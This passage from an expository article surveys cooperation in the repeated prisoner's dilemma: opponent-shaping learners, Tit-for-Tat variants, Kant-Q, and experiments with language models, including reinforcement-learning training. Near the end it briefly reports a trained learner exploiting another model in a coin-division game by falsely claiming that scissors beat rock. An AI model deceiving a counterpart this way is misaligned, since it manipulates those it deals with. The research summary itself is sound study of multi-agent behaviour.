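| M-FOS | Naive learner | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| DUOS | Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | SHAPER | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| DUOS | LOLA with estimated opponent | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| DUOS | DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 |

Learning to shape an opponent does not by itself lead to cooperation. M-FOS exploited the naive learner, but M-FOS and SHAPER mostly defected against each other. DUOS also exploited the naive learner. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in 16%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS's final strategy fixed from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so DUOS had gained its cooperation by changing strategy over time.

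DUOS cooperated with its copies in 93% of rounds. Training credited each copy with the average of both players' payoffs, so a copy gained nothing by taking points from the other. This makes the result weaker evidence that selfish learners cooperate than if each copy had been trained on its own payoff.

DUOS had the highest average payoff in the tournament, although it scored less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. Lee and colleagues compare this with Tit-for-Tat's wins in Axelrod's tournaments.

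Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce earlier results before including a method. LOLA passed easily, with an average payoff of −1.04 in Foerster and colleagues' game. Two newer methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, influence opponents through estimates of the opponents' values. Lee and colleagues reproduced LOQA's published result in one of three runs with the paper's settings and in none of three with the released code's settings. They could not reproduce Advantage Alignment's result in any of six runs, though they had to rebuild the method because no code was available for the experiment. The original finding that LOLA leads to cooperation in this small game is therefore better supported than some of the later claims.

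### Adding Tit-for-Tat to learned policies

A designer can avoid the instability of Tit-for-Tat by preventing the program from unlearning it. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, did this for games in which cooperating takes a sequence of actions. Their program first learns two policies by playing against itself, one that maximises the players' combined payoff and one that is selfish. A fixed rule then switches between them.

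The program starts with the cooperative policy and estimates how much its partner gains from each departure from cooperation. When the gain passes a threshold, the program switches to the selfish policy for long enough to make the departure unprofitable, then returns to cooperation. In Axelrod's game with γ = 0.9, the punishment must last two rounds, as it does for All-or-None.

Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that under certain conditions, even a partner that knows everything about the program does best by cooperating whenever the program does. They presented their program as a good choice for a single player and did not claim that two such programs form an equilibrium. They noted that two Tit-for-Tat players do not form one either.

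A partner that always defects can still exploit the program each time the program returns to cooperation. With two rounds of punishment in Axelrod's game, the defector scores 5, 1, 1 and then 5 again, an average of 2.33 a round. That is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, but the program averages only 0.67. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making the punishment longer after each offence.

Two copies that punish every defection can also get stuck retaliating against each other, as two Tit-for-Tat players can. After A slips, B defects for two rounds. A is still cooperating in the first of these, so it treats B's punishment as a new offence and starts its own punishment a round later. B returns to cooperation while A is still defecting, and the cycle continues. Each earns an average of 2 points a round. A higher threshold can prevent this by leaving small offences unpunished.

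*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar program that needs only its own payoffs. It estimates the other player's interests by calculating what it would expect to earn in that player's position. Its cooperative policy adds this estimate to its own expected payoff, and its hostile policy subtracts it. The program punishes for a fixed number of rounds when the other player's moves leave it worse off than it expected.

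They tested it against PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With only the cooperative policy, the program averaged 0.7 points a round and PPO averaged 3.7. With switching, the two players together earned 5.99 points a round out of a possible 6, whereas two PPO learners together earned 2. This fits the proof about Tit-for-Tat, since a patient learner facing a reciprocator should learn to cooperate. Cooperation lasted because the switching rule was fixed, so the reciprocator could not learn to stop punishing or to exploit its partner's cooperation.

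### Kant-Q and always-cooperate

*Kant-Q* changes the learner's goal from finding the best move given what the other player does, as in ordinary Q-learning, to finding the move that would be best if everyone made it. The learner updates its table only after rounds in which all players made the same move.

In Axelrod's game with γ = 0.9, the learner then compares cooperating together with defecting together, and never considers exploiting the other player. Cooperating is worth 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30, and defecting once before cooperating is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. These values are the same in all four states, so the learner always cooperates. In the experiments, two Kant-Q learners always cooperated, while two independent Q-learners always defected.

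Kant-Q cannot learn Tit-for-Tat. After a one-sided defection, two Tit-for-Tat players make different moves, but Kant-Q's table contains only one move, shared by both players, for each outcome. It also cannot punish a defector. Suppose a trained Kant-Q learner, with values of 30 for cooperating and 28 for defecting, meets a player that always defects. When it cooperates, the moves differ and it learns nothing. When it explores by defecting, the moves match, but the update leaves the value of defecting at 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. It therefore keeps cooperating and earns 0 in every round in which it does not explore, while the defector earns 5.

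An untrained learner would happen to do better against a constant defector because its initial values in the experiments lie between 0 and 1. The value of defecting would rise towards 10 while the value of cooperating did not change, so the learner would come to defect. *Kant-Q* suggests testing whether the other players follow the same reasoning and playing a best response if they do not. The test would have to distinguish a defector from another Kant-Q learner that is merely exploring.

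## Language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A language model differs from both kinds of player discussed so far. People write or select tournament programs for this game, and Q-learners build their strategies from the payoffs they earn in it. A language model first learns to predict text, including decades of writing about Axelrod's tournaments. Its developer then trains it for other purposes, such as answering questions and writing code. Neither stage requires its strategy to be a best response to itself, so the proof about mutual learning doesn't rule out a language model that plays Tit-for-Tat.

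In most experiments, researchers give a language model a prompt that describes the game and lists the moves so far, then ask for its next move. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same during a match, but its behaviour can change as the list grows. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models did about as well as the best classical strategies. When an opponent switched strategy during a match, the models responded within a few rounds.

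Adapting when an opponent changes its play doesn't by itself make a language model a learner in the sense of the proof. Tit-for-Tat responds to such a change after one round, and Downing adapted to each opponent in Axelrod's first tournament although its code never changed. With fixed weights and fixed instructions, a language model is in effect a single strategy with a long memory and some randomness.

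### How to tell the strategies apart

While two players cooperate without interruption, the state is always CC, and Tit-for-Tat, win-stay, lose-shift, Grim and always-cooperate all make the same move. An opponent that defects in rounds 3 and 4 separates them:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| Tit-for-Tat | C | C | C | D | D | C |
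| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Always-cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C |

Even this test cannot distinguish win-stay, lose-shift from Forgiver, a strategy that defects only after CD. The two differ only in state DC, which neither reaches in this match, so a complete test has to cover all four states.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, did this by asking about each state directly. Their prompt gave Axelrod's payoffs, called the moves L and R, and said what both players had chosen in the last round. They asked each model for its next move 50 times per state, and 50 times for an opening move. The models dated from 2024 and 2025. They cooperated this many times out of 50:

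| Model | First round | CC | CD | DC | DD | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous Tit-for-Tat |
| *Tit-for-Tat, for comparison* | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | |

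Pal and colleagues also let the five models play each other in matches of at least ten rounds. Every pair cooperated in every round, so none of the differences in the table appeared in these matches.

None of the models played Tit-for-Tat, but Claude and GPT-4o each differed from it in only one state. GPT-4o differed after DC, and Claude differed after DD, where it cooperated instead of defecting, a strategy called Forgiver. After a slip, two Forgiver players take turns defecting, as two Tit-for-Tat players do, but the next slip by either player soon restores cooperation. If slips are rare, two Forgiver players both cooperate in half the rounds and average 2.75 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two Tit-for-Tat players and almost 3 for two players using win-stay, lose-shift.

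Two of the five strategies are deterministic, so the results on mutual learning apply to them. GPT-4o's Grim would survive mutual learning if γ were above 1/2. Claude's Forgiver would not, because it prescribes different moves after CD and DC. Any player that discounts future payoffs does better by always defecting against Forgiver, as with win-stay, lose-shift in Axelrod's game. Forgiver is therefore no longer a Nash equilibrium once Pal and colleagues assume a 1% chance that each round is the last.

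Small changes to the prompt often produced a different strategy. Llama switched to Grim when the prompt stated a probability that the game would end, while Claude kept playing Forgiver even when that probability was 50%. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always when told to "Maximize your own number of points", and Claude switched to win-stay, lose-shift when told to "Play like a pro". Claude did play Tit-for-Tat in one variant of the game, but that variant was no longer a prisoner's dilemma because mutual defection gave the same payoff as mutual cooperation.

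The table also leaves out memory longer than one round. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds to Claude instead of just the last one, it no longer always cooperated after CC. It defected if the other player had exploited it in the round before CC.

### Models that choose their moves round by round

Most other studies infer a strategy from complete matches. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random, and estimated which known strategies best fitted their moves. All three rarely defected first. GPT-4 behaved more like Grim in another early experiment. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent defected once.

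In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models were shown all previous moves and told that the match would last ten rounds. Sixteen models, mostly smaller ones, played both each other and fixed strategies such as Tit-for-Tat and always-defect. The other nine, which were more capable, played only the fixed strategies.

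Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the first round, before either model could react to anything, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated at least 99% of the time and GPT-5 Nano less than 3%, so the different opponents they faced can't explain the gap.

Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after each move by its opponent, across all the cooperation games:

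| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso calls Claude's play close to Tit-for-Tat and Gemini's consistent with Grim, since Gemini forgave less. But forgiveness doesn't distinguish the two strategies, because neither cooperates after an opponent's defection. They differ only after DC, when the player defected and its opponent cooperated, and these figures combine DC with CC. A Grim player that moved 100 times after its opponent cooperated, 93 times in CC and 7 in DC, would cooperate 93% of the time, almost exactly Claude's rate. Affonso has published the full dataset, so someone could split the moves by all four states.

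Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, so its strategy must have depended on the round number and not just on the previous round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, when its opponent could no longer retaliate.

Affonso's results for Llama 3.3 70B are hard to reconcile with those of Pal and colleagues, who found that the same model always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Affonso used several games, announced the final round, showed the whole history and set the model to answer more randomly. Any of these differences might explain the discrepancy, and a strategy inferred in one setting may not carry over to another.

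A model's cooperation rate may not carry over to its next version. Cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The newest models Affonso tested were current in April 2026, and later work that year added a few more recent ones, such as GPT-5.6 Luna. Published results do not seem to cover the leading models of December 2026 yet.

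*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) paired five models with copies of themselves in 10,000 ten-round games. The models were Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompts listed penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 for T, R, P and S, all multiplied by a factor between 0.01 and 1,000. The conditions for Grim and win-stay, lose-shift depend only on ratios between payoff differences, so the factor should make no difference. But Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, and the other models' rates varied by 8 to 24 percentage points.

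Each prompt also described the player as either cooperative or selfish. Qwen and Grok cooperated more when described as selfish, whatever the size of the penalties.

Han and colleagues split the moves by all four states. In all five models, a player's own last move influenced its next move more than the other player's last move did, so the models were more likely to cooperate after CD than after DC, the opposite of Tit-for-Tat. A classifier labelled some players' moves as Tit-for-Tat, but in 95% of these cases the moves did not exactly fit Tit-for-Tat or any of the other three strategies considered.

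The apparent influence of a model's own last move may partly come from analyzing different games together. If a model always cooperates in half of its games and always defects in the rest, its next move always matches its last, even if it ignores the history. Qwen and Grok often cooperated for a whole game or defected for a whole game.

### Models that write whole strategies

A language model can also write a program in advance that plays the game for it. Willis and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate?*, and Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. For each prompt style, a model described 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which a model then turned into Python programs. The programs played each other in 1,000-round matches with Axelrod's payoffs.

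The scores then drove a simulation of evolution with twelve players. Each player had one of the three attitudes and used a random program of that type in each match. Attitudes that scored well spread until one had taken over the population. In the version with errors, each move had a 10% chance of flipping. With the plainest prompt, the aggressive attitude took over in this share of runs:

| Author of the programs | Equal start | Equal start, with errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with errors |
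|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Expected by chance* | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Without errors, the cooperative and neutral programs earned about 3 points a round with each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive programs earned only 1 point among themselves and less than 2 against the others. Errors removed much of this difference. When most players were aggressive at the start and moves could flip, the four newer models' results were close to chance.

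The models wrote aggressive programs because the researchers asked for them, so these results measure how well each kind of program scores, not how willing the models are to cooperate. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, its aggressive programs improved from about 1.6 to 2.6 points a round, and they took over in 23% of runs from an equal start, up from 2%.

As in Axelrod's tournaments, the finished programs do not learn, and evolution changes only how common each attitude is. Zúñiga Bolívar reports how often the programs cooperated and how much they earned, but not what they did in each of the four states, which would be easy to check because they are programs.

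### Training language models by reinforcement learning

Training a model by reinforcement learning on its own score makes it much more like the learners in the proof. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves. They used GRPO, which makes moves more likely if they led to a better result than those of comparable games. In the prompts, they called the moves A and B and never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma.

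Every model started with a higher score than two constant defectors would earn, and training brought it down towards that level. Learning from human writing made the models more cooperative at the start, but further training reduced that cooperation.

Piche and colleagues then tried Advantage Alignment, which has the same aim as LOLA. The computing cost of LOLA grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Advantage Alignment changes only the credit that each move receives. Let A₁(t) be player 1's advantage in round t, meaning how much better its move turned out than expected, and A₂(t) the same for player 2. Ordinary training credits player 1's move with A₁(t). Advantage Alignment credits it with

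A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + ...]

where β sets the strength of the extra term. If player 1 has done well in recent rounds, the bracket is positive, and training also favours moves that help player 2. If player 1 has done badly, the bracket is negative, and training favours moves that hurt player 2. The training rule itself therefore encourages reciprocity.

Copies of Qwen 2.5 7B trained with this term averaged 2.96 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma. Without it, they always defected and averaged 1.0. The model trained with the term cooperated with its copies and with a player that always cooperated. Against a player that always defected, it cooperated once and then defected.

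Piche and colleagues describe the learned policy as Tit-for-Tat-like, but tests against these three opponents cannot distinguish Tit-for-Tat from Grim because neither strategy reaches DC against any of them. Another game, in which two players exchange messages and then propose how to divide some coins, provides some evidence of forgiveness. In a published example, the trained model punished a greedy proposal and returned to cooperation after its partner did.

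In the same game, a new learner trained against the frozen model learned to cooperate, as a patient learner should against Tit-for-Tat. A learner trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model without this training, learned to exploit it, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock so that it appeared entitled to more coins.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down. Training also requires access to the other player's advantages, which a competitor would be unlikely to share.

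Researchers can instead change the model's reward. If both players receive the sum of their payoffs in Axelrod's game, cooperating earns 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and 5 instead of 2 against a defector. Cooperating then always earns more, so the learner has no reason to punish anyone. Piche and colleagues trained models on summed rewards in the coin game. The models cooperated almost perfectly with each other but earned 17.5 points a round against greedy players, who earned 50.6.

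*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024) trained models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on moral theories. Some rewards depended on the action itself and others on its consequences. Models that had learned a selfish strategy could unlearn it this way. *Pedagogical Games* tested whether such training carries over to other situations. Training on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated environments, but only when the games were repeated public goods games, in which players contribute to a common pool.

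### Repetition, reputation and contracts

Language models can also cooperate without special training if the rules make it worthwhile. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. In single-round games, all but GPT-4o defected almost every time.

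Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that should make cooperation possible among selfish players. In one, the players could let a mediator move for them, following a published plan that depended on who else had delegated. In another, they could agree on payments for particular moves. The figures show how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved, first with all six equally common and then after a simulation in which higher-scoring models spread:

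| Arrangement | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, who can see a player's past moves | 32% | not tested |
| The same, plus the history of past partners | 23% | not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The high figure for repetition after selection is consistent with the results on mutual learning. Selection only changes how common each model is, so a model that punishes defection cannot learn to stop doing so.

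The payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Changing this to 70% or 90% had little effect on cooperation. The models may have ignored the probability, as Claude did in the experiments by Pal and colleagues. But a player that took it into account might have behaved the same way, because with these payoffs Grim can sustain cooperation at any probability above 50%.

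### Cooperation without adaptation

Two copies of a model may cooperate because each predicts that the other will make the same choice, rather than to avoid retaliation. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger who was likely to make the same choices as they did with a copy of themselves. Cooperation based on expected similarity resembles Kant-Q's reasoning, and it makes games between copies a poor test of reciprocity.

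In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) examined another possibility, that models cooperate by habit. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone loses their remaining units with a known probability. A fair share is therefore 20 units per player, and contributing is worthwhile for the group only if the probability of loss is above one half.

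The five models were those Han and colleagues tested, with GPT-5.6 Luna in place of GPT-5.4 Nano. Four contributed about a fair share at every level of risk above zero, while Grok 4.20 usually contributed much more. All except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even when there was no risk and so nothing to gain by contributing. In answer to separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which choice had the higher payoff at each level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

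When told that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini cut their contributions at zero risk from about 20 units to almost nothing, but they still contributed a full share at 10% risk. Under this prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave less at low risk than at high risk, contributing about 8 units at 10% and 20 at 90%.

Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners. The models made the best possible contributions in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best choice was to contribute the fair share. Groups of different models had a weakness that did not appear in groups of copies. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but five copies of Gemini and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round.
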